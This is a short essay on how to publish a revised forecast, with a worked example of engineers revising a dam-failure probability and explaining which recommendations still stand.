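A forecaster who revises a published figure should give the old and new figures for the same event, deadline, condition and statistic. Newspapers, for example, overstated the delay in the AI 2027 forecasts because they compared a mode with a median. The forecaster should take the old figure from a written record, since Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

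The forecaster should then say how much of the change came from corrected data, a new model, a new judgement and the passing of time. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that readers will find it easier to drop the old figure if they learn what produced it. Finally, she should list which conclusions still hold and which don't, and attach the notice to the original forecast, where people who look it up will see it.

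For example, engineers who had warned about a dam at the start of 2026 might write this two years later:

> In 2026 we gave the dam a 10% chance of failing before 2040 if nobody strengthened it. We now put that chance at 4%. Correcting an error in the rainfall record lowered it by 5.4 percentage points, and two years without a failure lowered it by another 0.6. We still recommend strengthening the dam, which is worth doing at any probability above 2%. Our count of the homes in the valley hasn't changed, because it didn't use the rainfall record. We withdraw our advice to close the valley road every winter, because that was worth doing only at a probability above 5%.
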